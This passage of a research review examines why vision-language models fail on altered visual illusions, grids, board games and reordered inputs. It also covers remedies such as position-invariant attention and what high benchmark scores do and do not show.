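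The companies' models differ more clearly when the targets are missing. Sun and colleagues showed models the rings with no circles inside and asked the usual questions. GPT-5 answered every time as if there were two equal circles, while the Claude and Qwen models never did. All the OpenAI and Google models also gave the textbook answer when shown Müller-Lyer arrowheads without the lines. That mistake is a little more understandable, since the arrowheads still mark out two distances to compare.

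When the models were told to disregard prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible, GPT-5's score on altered size illusions rose from 2% to 66%, but its score on the originals fell from 98% to 14%. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But its average over the two kinds of picture fell from 50% to 40%, so it had become no better at telling equal sizes from unequal ones. It still got every pair of equal bare circles right, so the instruction hadn't simply made it answer "different" to everything.

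GPT-5 may have interpreted the instruction to rely on "direct visual perception" as a request to report how the circles *look*. VI-Probe can't settle this, because the answer "different" doesn't show which circle the model judged larger.

### New drawings and a ladder of instructions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked models to name a side, and separated how a picture looks from what is in it. The November 2026 study covers 25 illusions in newly drawn pictures with varied colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the misleading parts. In the reversed Ebbinghaus figure, the rings are swapped, so the other circle looks larger.

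Swapping the rings changes the answer to "Which circle *looks* larger?" but not to "Which circle *is* larger?", because the two circles remain equal.

Watanabe put the same question about each picture at eight steps, or rungs. For two lines, they run as follows:

| Rung | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that one line is slightly longer, then "which looks longer?" |
| 0 | "Which line looks longer?" |
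| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| 3 | That the picture is an illusion |
| 4 | The kind of illusion |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | That the lines are equal, then "even so, which line looks longer?" |

The question at every rung except 2 is about appearance. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, with reasoning off and on, and repeated each prompt 16 times, for a total of 460,800 answers.

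The "even so" on rung 6 invites the model to name a side, and a model may also just prefer "left" or "top". To cancel such habits, Watanabe took only the answers that named a side and calculated the share that named the one the illusion favours:

$$D=\frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}}+n_{\text{other side}}}$$

This measure pools normal and reversed pictures, so a model that always chooses "left" scores 0.5. A score well above 0.5 means a model's answers follow the rings. For yes/no illusions, the measure is how much more often a model gives the illusion answer when shown the illusion than when shown the control.

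| Model | Reasoning | Illusion answers, "actually" (rung 2) | Illusion answers after hearing the truth (rung 6) | Illusions where the picture drove the effect (rung 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 | on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

Only the warning and the question about the physical fact reduced the illusion answers; telling the models that they were looking at an illusion, or even naming it, didn't. At rung 6, $D$ was 0.85 for Sonnet with reasoning and 0.77 for Haiku with reasoning, but 0.55 for Haiku without it, which is close to chance. On the Ebbinghaus figure, whenever Sonnet named a side, it chose the circle surrounded by small ones.

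With "reasoning on", the models could reason but didn't have to. Haiku reasoned in 99% of calls and Sonnet in 31%, so Sonnet's "on" and "off" settings differ less than their labels suggest.

Watanabe's results, like VI-Probe's, suggest that a model may answer from the figure's general shape. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs at the corners make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which should have made the triangle disappear, but both models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also reported a spiral or movement in the controls for three other illusions. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models' own answers.

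Other results suggest that the models had also looked at the details. When the rings changed places, the answers switched sides too. At rung −1, where the false statement contradicted the illusion, at least 81% of the answers that named a side still named the one the illusion favors. On the controls, Sonnet agreed with the false statement about 84% of the time, so it wasn't ignoring such statements in general. But a model could give all these answers by finding the small circles and recalling that a circle among them looks larger. Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish this strategy from something like human perception.

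The two studies seem to disagree on rung 2, but Watanabe's study never combines rings with unequal circles. In that study, Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer when asked which item was actually larger, and it detected real differences of 10% almost every time. Those differences appeared only in controls, however. Every Ebbinghaus figure with rings, normal or reversed, had equal circles, so a model could pass by recalling that the circles are always equal. GPT-5 got all the equivalent pictures in VI-Probe right and still failed when the circles became unequal. Watanabe's study therefore can't show whether Anthropic's newer models still fail this way.

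### A remedy that alters the picture again

Several teams tried to correct these failures in a competition run by the DataCV Workshop (2026). They had to answer yes/no questions about pictures of original and altered illusions from VI-Probe, and could use prompts and tools but no training.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes as much of the illusion as possible before the model receives the image. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the software keeps only the orange pixels of the two inner circles, which deletes the surrounding circles. It then mirrors the left half and lays it half-transparently over the right half. If one circle is larger, a visible ring appears around the edge. The prompt explains what a ring means, and Claude Opus 4.6 only has to report whether there is one. The final answer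 is the majority of five responses.

On the 630 test pictures, a basic version scored 57%. Better picture processing, including reference lines, raised that to 73%, and new prompts with voting raised it to 90%. Voting added about 3 points on a small sample, so most of the last gain probably came from the prompts. The final system got 99% of the original pictures right and 82% of the altered ones. Some prompts are still biased towards the textbook answer. The Müller-Lyer prompt tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic", so it misses small real differences.

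The 90% is also hard to reconcile with another account of the competition. Zha and colleagues report finishing second, half a point behind the winner. In *Beyond Shortcuts*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), who used only prompts, also report finishing second, but with 69%, and their ranking lists a winning score of 72%. The two papers can't be describing the same ranking, and neither explains the difference.

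The method would probably help little with a puzzle of unknown type, because it chooses a routine by looking for keywords such as "size", "length" and "parallel" in the question. "Are the two circles the same size?" goes to the right routine, but "Which circle is bigger?" contains none of the keywords. Rewording a question can therefore stop the method from working even when the answer stays the same. Making the circles red might also stop it, since the routine for this figure looks for orange.

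When a question contains no keyword, the method applies a general treatment with a grid, stronger contrast and views at several scales. Zha and colleagues report no test of this treatment, and the keywords sorted every question in the competition correctly. The closest evidence is a comparison on a small sample, in which the unaided model scored 63%, generic sharpening and contrast scored 75%, and the full method scored 98%. This comparison is unreliable because the methods may not have been tested on the same pictures. The full method's score fits the sample of 63 pictures that the paper describes, but the other two scores fit a sample of 51.

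In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) took a more general approach, giving Gemini Flash models a few all-purpose tools for drawing lines, cropping and placing crops side by side, with written advice on which to use for each kind of question. They report that accuracy held steady when some stacked colour bands in the test changed from vertical to horizontal. This is a modest step towards handling unfamiliar puzzles, since the advice still covers a fixed list of question types.

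### People, models and rulers

People get the unaltered Ebbinghaus figure wrong because the rings affect how large the circles look, not because they are relying on a remembered answer. The effect persists even after they have measured both circles and know that they are equal. People have no trouble when the circle that looks larger really is larger. GPT-5 gets the original right but fails on the altered version. Ullman concedes that someone who knows the figure might also glance at an altered copy and say that the circles are equal, but a closer look would correct the mistake.

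Models can also make human-like errors on illusions they don't recognize. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a figure so obscure that models failed to name it in any of 80 attempts. It shows a short sloping line and a column of eleven dots. The task is to pick the dot the line would hit if it continued, which is the top one. Only six of 131 people chose it when counting from the top, and the group's average answer was about four dots too low. Five models erred in the same direction, by five to eight dots.

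Recall of a famous figure can't explain the shared direction of the errors. But when the right answer is the top dot, every error has to be downwards. A model that always picked the middle dot would be five dots too low, and three of the five models were within 0.2 of that. The shared direction is therefore weak evidence that models see the figure as people do. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 occasionally made the opposite error to people on the Ebbinghaus figure, judging the circle among larger ones to be bigger.

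Wang and Wang gave their model a drawing tool that it could use like a ruler. When a line might be curved, the model drew a straight line at the same height and enlarged the area around both. It nearly always put the reference line in the right place, but it often reported that the original line was straight even when that line visibly curved away from the reference.

Something similar happened with colours when a tool returned codes for two greys that differed by a single step, and the model treated them as the same. That may be sensible, because no one could see the difference, and Wang and Wang note that JPEG compression can shift a colour by several steps.

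## Why do small changes alter the answers, and what reduces the effect?

Small changes can alter a model's answers for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others. Suppose a model solves the row-of-shapes puzzle and then fails on an altered version. It may be recalling the answer to a version from its training. It may misread the new picture, for example by placing the star one shape too far to the left. It may read the row correctly but reason badly, and name the shape to the right of the star. Or its answer may depend on where each part of the puzzle sits in the input, so that reordering the same four options changes its choice.

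The altered animals and illusions give the best evidence that models recall the usual answer, because most of the wrong answers there fit the original picture. But recall can't explain failures on random grids and newly generated game boards, which have no usual answer.

### Misreading the picture

One way to test for misreading is to give a model the same content in two forms, one easier to read than the other. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) did this with 15 grids of 15 × 15 cells. One image of each grid used typed symbols, with # for a filled cell and a full stop for an empty one, and the other used black and white squares. Both versions were image files, so both went through the visual encoder. Three models had to copy the grids without running code.

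| Model | Symbols: cells right | Symbols: F1 | Squares: cells right | Squares: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 83% | 67% | 30% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91% | 84% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 84% | 63% | 73% | 29% |

F1 combines two shares: how many of the cells that a model marked as filled really were, and how many of the filled cells it found. (The paper's abstract says that accuracy on squares fell as low as 60%, but the lowest figure in its results is 65%.)

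The scores for squares are worse than they look. On average, about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a model that returned an empty grid would have got 73% of the cells right. Marking 60 random cells in every grid would give an F1 of about 27%, and Claude and Gemini scored barely higher than that.

The models failed in different ways. Claude marked too few cells, while ChatGPT marked too many on dense grids and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 cells. Gemini did fairly well on the five sparsest grids, with an F1 of 68%, but covered the denser ones with repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture.

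Levental suggests that models locate things well when they can recognise them as text characters, and poorly otherwise. A simpler explanation is that the dot in every empty cell of the typed version makes it easier to count along a row. If so, grid lines should help with the squares, but adding them raised Claude's F1 only from 30% to 33%. The experiment is small, with one run per condition (the better of two for Gemini) through the companies' websites, but the F1 gaps of 34 to 54 points are probably too large to be chance.

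In *Lost in the Grid* (November 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues made a larger comparison by giving seven models the same boards as pictures and as text. Most of the boards came from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They tested the models on whole levels and on the steps that a solution depends on, such as locating a marked cell and predicting the result of one move. Each cell in the table below gives the score from pictures, then the score from text.

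| Model | Locating a cell | Predicting one move | Solving the level, up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87% / 84% |
| GPT-6.1 | 90% / 99% | 99% / 98% | 81% / 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23% / 83% | 50% / 81% | 6% / 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 30% / 81% | 29% / 29% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

Misreading the board clearly held back Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In 78% of the cases where it predicted a move wrongly from a picture, it had also got the player's location wrong. Of its wrong locations, 47% were only one cell off. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the board raised its accuracy at locating cells from 23% to 75%, so it could evidently read the numbers but had trouble counting rows and columns without them.

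The two leading models lost little performance when they worked from pictures of Sokoban boards. Nearly all their failures were planning errors, in which they pushed a box where it made the level unsolvable. But GPT-6.1's reading depended heavily on the drawing style. It located 97.5% of the marked cells in mazes drawn in the main style, but only 43% in mazes with flat colours and no grid lines. Adding numbers along the edge raised this to 89%. The new style is an answer-preserving change because it moves nothing in the maze, yet it made a model from autumn 2026 lose more than half of its right answers.

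### Errors after a correct reading

Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct has a different problem. It predicted only 29% of single moves correctly from text, where guessing would give 20%, so better image recognition wouldn't have helped. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the board with a statement of what was in the two cells ahead of the player, the model got 98% right. It could apply the game's rules but couldn't find the relevant cells, even on a board written out as text.

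*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) looked for reasoning errors in puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, such as completing a sequence or picking the odd one out. For 209 of the 1,391 puzzles, people checked a written description of everything visible and made sure it didn't give away the rule or the answer. Each model had to describe the puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 judged whether the model's description agreed with the checked one.

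Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o got about 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong even when their descriptions were judged correct. At first sight, these are reasoning errors. The percentages in the paper also allow us to work out how often each model was right after a faulty description:

| Model | Correct descriptions | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
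|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12% | 13 of 25 | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 90 of 130 | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |

GPT-4o nearly always failed after a faulty description. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well after a faulty one as after a correct one, so their descriptions are a poor guide to what they have read. They may leave out details they later use. A model may also write a good enough description and still misread something that matters. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 6% to 8% of these two models' descriptions. Some of the 9% to 12% may therefore be misreading.

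A second experiment is more convincing, though it covers only the three older models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the models the checked description along with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on sequences rose from 38% to 67%, so misreading the picture had caused many of its errors. GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles, depending on the type. Because the description already supplied the visual content, most of GPT-4o's remaining errors are probably reasoning errors.

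*VRIQ* has no altered versions of its puzzles, so it can't show how many changed answers begin with a reasoning error. It also leaves out rotation and 3D puzzles from this analysis, because a text description would have lost too much detail or revealed the solution.

### How the order of the input gets into the answer

Shuffling the answer options leaves the picture and the problem unchanged, so it can affect the model's answer only because the model's calculation depends on position. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces this dependence to attention. The other parts of the network process each token separately and give the same result wherever the token appears.

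For token $i$, attention takes a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information token $j$ passes on, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The score depends on the content of the two tokens and, through their position codes, on how far apart they are.

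To use invented numbers, say that content alone gives "triangle" a score of 1.2 and "circle" a score of 1.0, and that the position code subtracts 0.05 for every token of distance. If "triangle" is ten tokens back and "circle" is four, their scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so "circle" gets more weight. If they swap places, "triangle" scores 1.0 and "circle" 0.5. Real codes usually rotate the vectors instead of subtracting a number, but they also tend to give distant tokens less weight.

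Order also matters because the limit $j\le i$ lets the last option's tokens draw on all the other options, while the earlier options' tokens cannot draw on the last. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that this effect builds up from layer to layer. Every later token already contains information from the earliest ones, so drawing on any later token brings in more of the beginning. This favours early tokens, while the position codes favour recent ones.

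Together the two can leave the middle positions at a disadvantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for each layer adding its result to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. With that included, the predicted influence of each position closely matched measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the profile was often U-shaped. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on series of images, doing best at both ends.

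Cheng and colleagues tested these explanations by intervening in three small open models. They first measured how much the probabilities of the options varied with order at each step of the calculation. The variation was zero at the input to the first layer and appeared as soon as attention ran.

They then gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 75 questions in all 24 orders of four options, and its flip rate was 51%. Tying the position codes to each option's content, so that an option kept its code wherever it stood, raised the flip rate to 80%. Fixing which options could draw on which, without tying the codes, raised it to 73%. Doing both cut it to 4%. Each change alone probably made things worse because it left the codes inconsistent with the permitted connections, which never happened in the model's training.

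### Picture first or question first

Putting the picture before or after the question is an especially clean test of the effect of order, because the words and pixels stay the same. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) compared the two orders on three open models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Results were 6 to 26 points better with the picture first in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

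InternVL2-8B had the largest gap, on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are hard to answer without the picture. It scored 62% with the picture first and 36% with the question first. With no picture it scored 29%, so putting the question first removed most of the benefit of seeing the picture. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64% with the picture first and 45% with the question first.

One-directional attention partly explains why the order of the image and question matters. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the question comes first, its tokens can't draw on the image. But the tokens at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, can draw on everything in either order, so the information is still available. Training data may also contribute. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that too many training examples use the same conventional order.

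Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to find where the two arrangements diverge inside InternVL2-8B. They ran each question with the picture first and again with the question first. At one layer, they copied the last token's vector from the picture-first run into the question-first run and let the calculation continue. They counted how often this corrected an answer that had been right with the picture first and wrong with the question first. Copying before layer 17 rarely corrected the answer. The success rate rose sharply between layers 18 and 20 of the model's 32, then levelled off.

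The experiment shows the depth at which the last token's vector receives the information needed for the answer, but not where the question-first run goes wrong. The model produces its answer from that vector, so copying it late in the network carries over most of the answer, wherever the failure began. The result therefore doesn't establish that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

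The results of attempted repairs are also consistent with a less localised cause. Retraining layers 16 to 20 raised question-first accuracy by 26.2 points, and retraining layers 5 to 9 raised it by nearly as much, 25.2 points.

### Which remedy reaches which cause

Most of the remedies address only one of the four causes. Researchers have tried only two of the remedies in the table, image tools and longer reasoning, on familiar objects with a changed detail, so the table's entries on recall for the other remedies are inferences.

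| Remedy | Can reach | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Shared positions with distillation | position | recall, misreading, reasoning errors |
| Retraining on each question as it arrives | position (order of picture and question) | recall, most misreading and reasoning errors |
| Training on board reading | misreading of similar boards | reasoning errors, position |
| Row and column numbers | misreading of locations | reasoning errors, position |
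| Cropping and zooming | misreading of small details | position, most reasoning errors |
| Code that computes the answer | misreading, some reasoning errors, perhaps recall | position |
| Longer reasoning | some reasoning errors, part of the position effect | most misreading and recall |

Asking a model to restate its material is a weak remedy for position effects, because when Paruchuri and colleagues tried one such prompt, it reduced answer flips on a text task but not on pictures.

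Longer reasoning reduces the effect more. The gap between picture-first and question-first accuracy on MMStar was 19 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 7 points for the version that reasons before answering. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the gap hardly shrank, from 6 points to 5. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

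### Making the order irrelevant

Cheng and colleagues tackle position at its source, by changing the model so that it has no way to register the order. For a question with four options, their method works like this:

1. Every option starts at the same position number, as if all four were printed on top of one another. The text after the options starts beyond the end of the longest one.
2. The tokens of one option can't draw on the tokens of another.
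3. The tokens after the options, where the model forms its answer, can draw on all four.

With exact arithmetic, any order of the options must then give the same answer. But hardware rounds numbers, and in the test with 75 questions LLaVA still had a flip rate of 7%. The rate fell to zero with more precise arithmetic, or when the additions always ran in the same order. More precise arithmetic did not help the original model, which still flipped on 52% of the questions, so rounding is only a small part of the problem.

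The same method handles reordering of answer options, images, worked examples that each pair an image with a text, and the picture and question themselves. When the picture and question trade places, step 2 would do harm because the question has to be combined with its picture, so the method drops that step and lets information pass both ways between them.

A model that was not trained on such inputs does somewhat worse on them. With attention blocked between the parts, average accuracy fell in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test. To recover the lost accuracy, Cheng and colleagues used distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. They ran the original model on about 1,600 multiple-choice questions in their usual order and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then adjusted a small set of added weights in the altered model's attention until its probabilities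 came close to the recorded ones.

The table shows the results before and after the whole treatment, averaged over three models and two datasets for each kind of reordering.

| What changes order | Flip rate | Average accuracy | All-versions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 27% → 2% | 66% → 66% | 54% → 65% |
| Images | 14% → under 1% | 68% → 80% | 62% → 80% |
| Worked examples | 32% → 3% | 60% → 58% | 52% → 57% |
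| Picture and question | 34% → 1% | 59% → 60% | 45% → 60% |

The flips almost disappear, but accuracy improves little except with images. The models now give the same answer in every order, even when it is wrong. Most of the gain on images comes from 153 questions about pairs of books, on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 61% to 87% and InternVL3.5-4B's from 53% to 80%.

Taking a majority vote over all the orders also removes the effect of order, but it needs up to 24 runs per question, while the new method needs one. Compared with voting, the new method's all-versions accuracy was about 4 points higher with Qwen, 3 points higher with InternVL, and 1 point lower with LLaVA.

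Someone has to specify which parts are interchangeable, and a mistake would hurt accuracy on questions like the one about camera movement, where the answer depends on the order of the photographs. The method also doesn't change the layout within each picture, so it can't help a model that is less accurate in one corner of a picture than in another. It requires access to a model's weights, and it was tested only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

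Gupta and Gandelsman reduce the accuracy lost when the question comes before the picture by adjusting the model while it is in use. For each new question, the software runs both orders and changes the weights in a few small steps to move the question-first probabilities towards the picture-first ones. It then answers and resets the weights before the next question. This raised InternVL2-8B's question-first accuracy on MMStar from 36% to 62%, matching its picture-first score. Moving both sets of probabilities equally towards each other raised it by only 10 points.

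Putting the picture first gets nearly the same result as the repair with less computation. The repair needs the picture-first answer anyway, and it improved picture-first accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### Training a model to read boards

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce misreading by training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about what is where on a board. They updated only the visual encoder and its link to the language model, so any improvement had to come from reading the board better.

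| Test, from pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a cell in Sokoban | 23% | 91% |
| Solving Sokoban levels, up to three moves at a time | 6% | 20% |
| Solving mazes, a game absent from the training | 14% | 67% |
| Solving mazes from another generator, familiar drawing style | 11% | 64% |
| Solving the same mazes in a new drawing style | 8% | 17% |
| Solving mazes from VSP, an independent benchmark | 49% | 18% |
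| MMStar | 73% | 56% |

The trained model's skill carried over to a new game but not to every new drawing style. On the mazes from another generator, changing only the drawing style cut its success rate from 64% to 17%. The model could still locate 88% of the marked cells in the new style, but it also had to tell walls from floor along the whole route, and it had been trained to do that on only two sets of graphics.

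The losses on VSP and MMStar are more serious. The training made the model worse at reading pictures unlike those in its training data, while its scores on text stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues intended the training to test their diagnosis, not to be a finished remedy. Mixing in ordinary pictures might prevent the damage, but they do not report trying this.

The training also did not help a model with a different weakness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned to locate every marked cell, yet its accuracy at predicting a move stayed at 21%, which is chance. Further training on the rules raised that to 84%, but the model still couldn't keep track of a series of moves and solved no levels.

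Printing row and column numbers on the board is a much simpler remedy. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's success rate at Sokoban from 6% to 19%, almost as much as the training did, without changing the model. But it only makes sense for pictures laid out as a grid.

### Cropping, zooming and code

Image tools let a model work on a picture while it reasons. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, on all of their puzzles with and without a tool for running code. The model could use the code to crop, enlarge and rotate the pictures.

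| Puzzles | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and realistic images, all types | 56% | 83% |
| Abstract shapes, all types | 34% | 50% |
| Rotation, realistic images | 40% | 92% |
| Rotation, abstract shapes | 42% | 68% |
| Completing a matrix, realistic images | 62% | 75% |

These gains are large, and they are largest where a program can do the hard part, such as rotating a figure and comparing it with each option. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from this, from sharper views of the picture, or from the extra computing time. Some newer models also need the tool less. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85% of the abstract rotation puzzles but only 35% of the realistic ones.

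Cropping helps most when the software has shrunk a large picture and lost detail, since an enlarged crop restores it. Otherwise the benefit is less clear. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) reports that many models trained to use tools such as cropping do as well or better without them. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies indicating that most of the improvement from this training comes from the model's own ability, not the images the tools return.

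With most of these tools, the model still has to interpret the output. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with an approach in which the model writes a program and the program's output is the answer. The difference matters because a model that interprets the output can still give a remembered answer. In the experiments with a drawing tool on altered illusions, the model placed its reference line correctly and then often reported that a visibly curved line was straight. A program that measured the line and printed the result would prevent that mistake, as long as the model wrote the right program and didn't assume the usual answer when writing it.

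## When a model scores high on a visual benchmark, is the task solved?

A high score shows that a model can answer a benchmark's questions in the form they appear there, but not necessarily that it can do the task in general. That conclusion requires further assumptions, and for several visual benchmarks at least one of them is false.

Suppose a model scores 95% on 1,000 rows of shapes like the one with the star and the triangle, and its developer announces that it can tell which object is to the left of another. To get from the score to the announcement, we have to assume four things:

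| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The questions represent the task | Every row has four shapes, well apart, but the claim also covers crowded photographs |
| The answers depend on the picture | "Triangle" is right so often that a model can score well by guessing it |
| The model didn't learn the answers in training | The rows, or close copies of them, were online before training |
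| The score survives irrelevant changes | The model fails when the shapes are outlines instead of solid |

For a score of 95% on 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. That margin only describes how much the score might change with another 1,000 questions made in the same way, so it doesn't cover the effect of small changes to the puzzles.

### How often benchmark designers check

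Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports a claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 27% took some of their questions from whatever source was convenient. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

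Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Exams for people also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because people don't need that check. Bean and colleagues recommend adding such variations for models, which do need it.

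Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in detail. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, but models scored clearly lower on a new set of similar questions, probably because the models had learned some of the originals in training. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The same score can therefore be good evidence of performance on school maths but poor evidence of a broader ability such as logical reasoning.

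Another check is to compare scores across benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), if several tests measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together to some degree. Scores on vision tests haven't always done so. In 2024, GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established visual benchmarks but lost to it on BlindTest, a set of very simple drawings.

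### Right answers from a damaged picture

To find out how much a score depends on the picture, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, damaged or removed the pictures in three benchmarks and tested seven open models. One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks whether a particular object is in the picture. These are the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model they tested:

| Benchmark | Original picture | Three quarters blacked out | Mostly replaced by noise | No picture |
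|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| A-OKVQA | 90% | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| MME | 92% | 81% | 81% | 54% |

With no picture, all seven models dropped to roughly 50% to 57% on POPE and MME, which is close to chance on yes/no questions. On A-OKVQA they scored between 38% and 51%, which Lan and colleagues also describe as near chance. But that benchmark normally has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If they kept all four, the models were getting many answers from the words alone.

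The scores on damaged pictures are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy overstates how closely models rely on visual detail. But a quarter of a photograph may still show the object, or enough of a kitchen to support a reasonable guess about a fridge. Lan and colleagues didn't test people on the damaged pictures, so we don't know how far the scores should have fallen.

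Lan and colleagues ran a more precise test that altered only the object in the question. They took POPE questions for which the right answer was yes. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 96% of them with the original picture, 90% after the researchers painted the object black, and 74% after they covered it with a black box. A baseball glove painted black still has the shape of a glove, so "yes" can still be a reasonable answer there. But when the researchers replaced objects with unrelated ones, which made "no" the right answer, six models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, including Qwen3-VL-32B at 35%. Apparently, the rest of the scene made the missing object seem likely enough for the models to answer yes.

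Removing an object can also weaken a model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" fell relative to "no" after each of these edits, even when "yes" remained more likely. A benchmark that records only the final answer doesn't measure this shift.

Leading commercial models can also describe a picture they were never given. In one example from *MIRAGE* (2026), models were asked to identify the celestial object "shown in this image", but no image was provided. Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. A model that invents a typical picture will often answer correctly on a benchmark that mostly uses typical pictures.

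### BlindTest and the tests that followed

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) built BlindTest to measure vision with as little help from knowledge as possible. Their paper, *Vision language models are blind*, cites earlier work which found that 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a popular benchmark of college-level problems, don't require the picture. They avoided real eye charts, partly because these are all over the internet and partly because GPT-4o already read them very well. Instead, they drew lines, circles and squares for seven tasks.

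The table gives results for two of the four models the paper tested. It has eight rows because it lists overlapping circles and overlapping pentagons separately, while the paper counts them as one task.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the points where two lines cross | 33% | 42% | 75% |
| Telling whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 76% | 91% |
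| Naming the circled letter in a word | 6% | 74% | 88% |
| Counting overlapping circles | 20% | 41% | 66% |
| Counting overlapping pentagons | 20% | 20% | 78% |
| Counting nested squares | 25% | 56% | 92% |
| Counting the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 40% | 74% |
| Counting the paths between two subway stations | 33% | 53% | 58% |
| Average | 24% | 50% | 78% |

The average over all four models was 58%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%, but they didn't test any.

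The models had the separate skills that some of these tasks seem to need. They could read the word and recognise a red circle perfectly when each appeared alone, but often couldn't tell which letter the circle surrounded. On the line and circle tasks, the models did about equally well at three image sizes, so low resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the encoder turns the picture into vectors before the question can have any influence. The encoder therefore can't capture more detail about the gap between two circles when the question is about that gap.

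Newer models soon did better on tests like these. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) accept this as a sign of sharper vision, but point out that a model can solve most of these tasks by extracting a few facts from the picture and reasoning about them in words. They designed three tasks that require going back and forth across a picture, and tested the leading models of May 2025.

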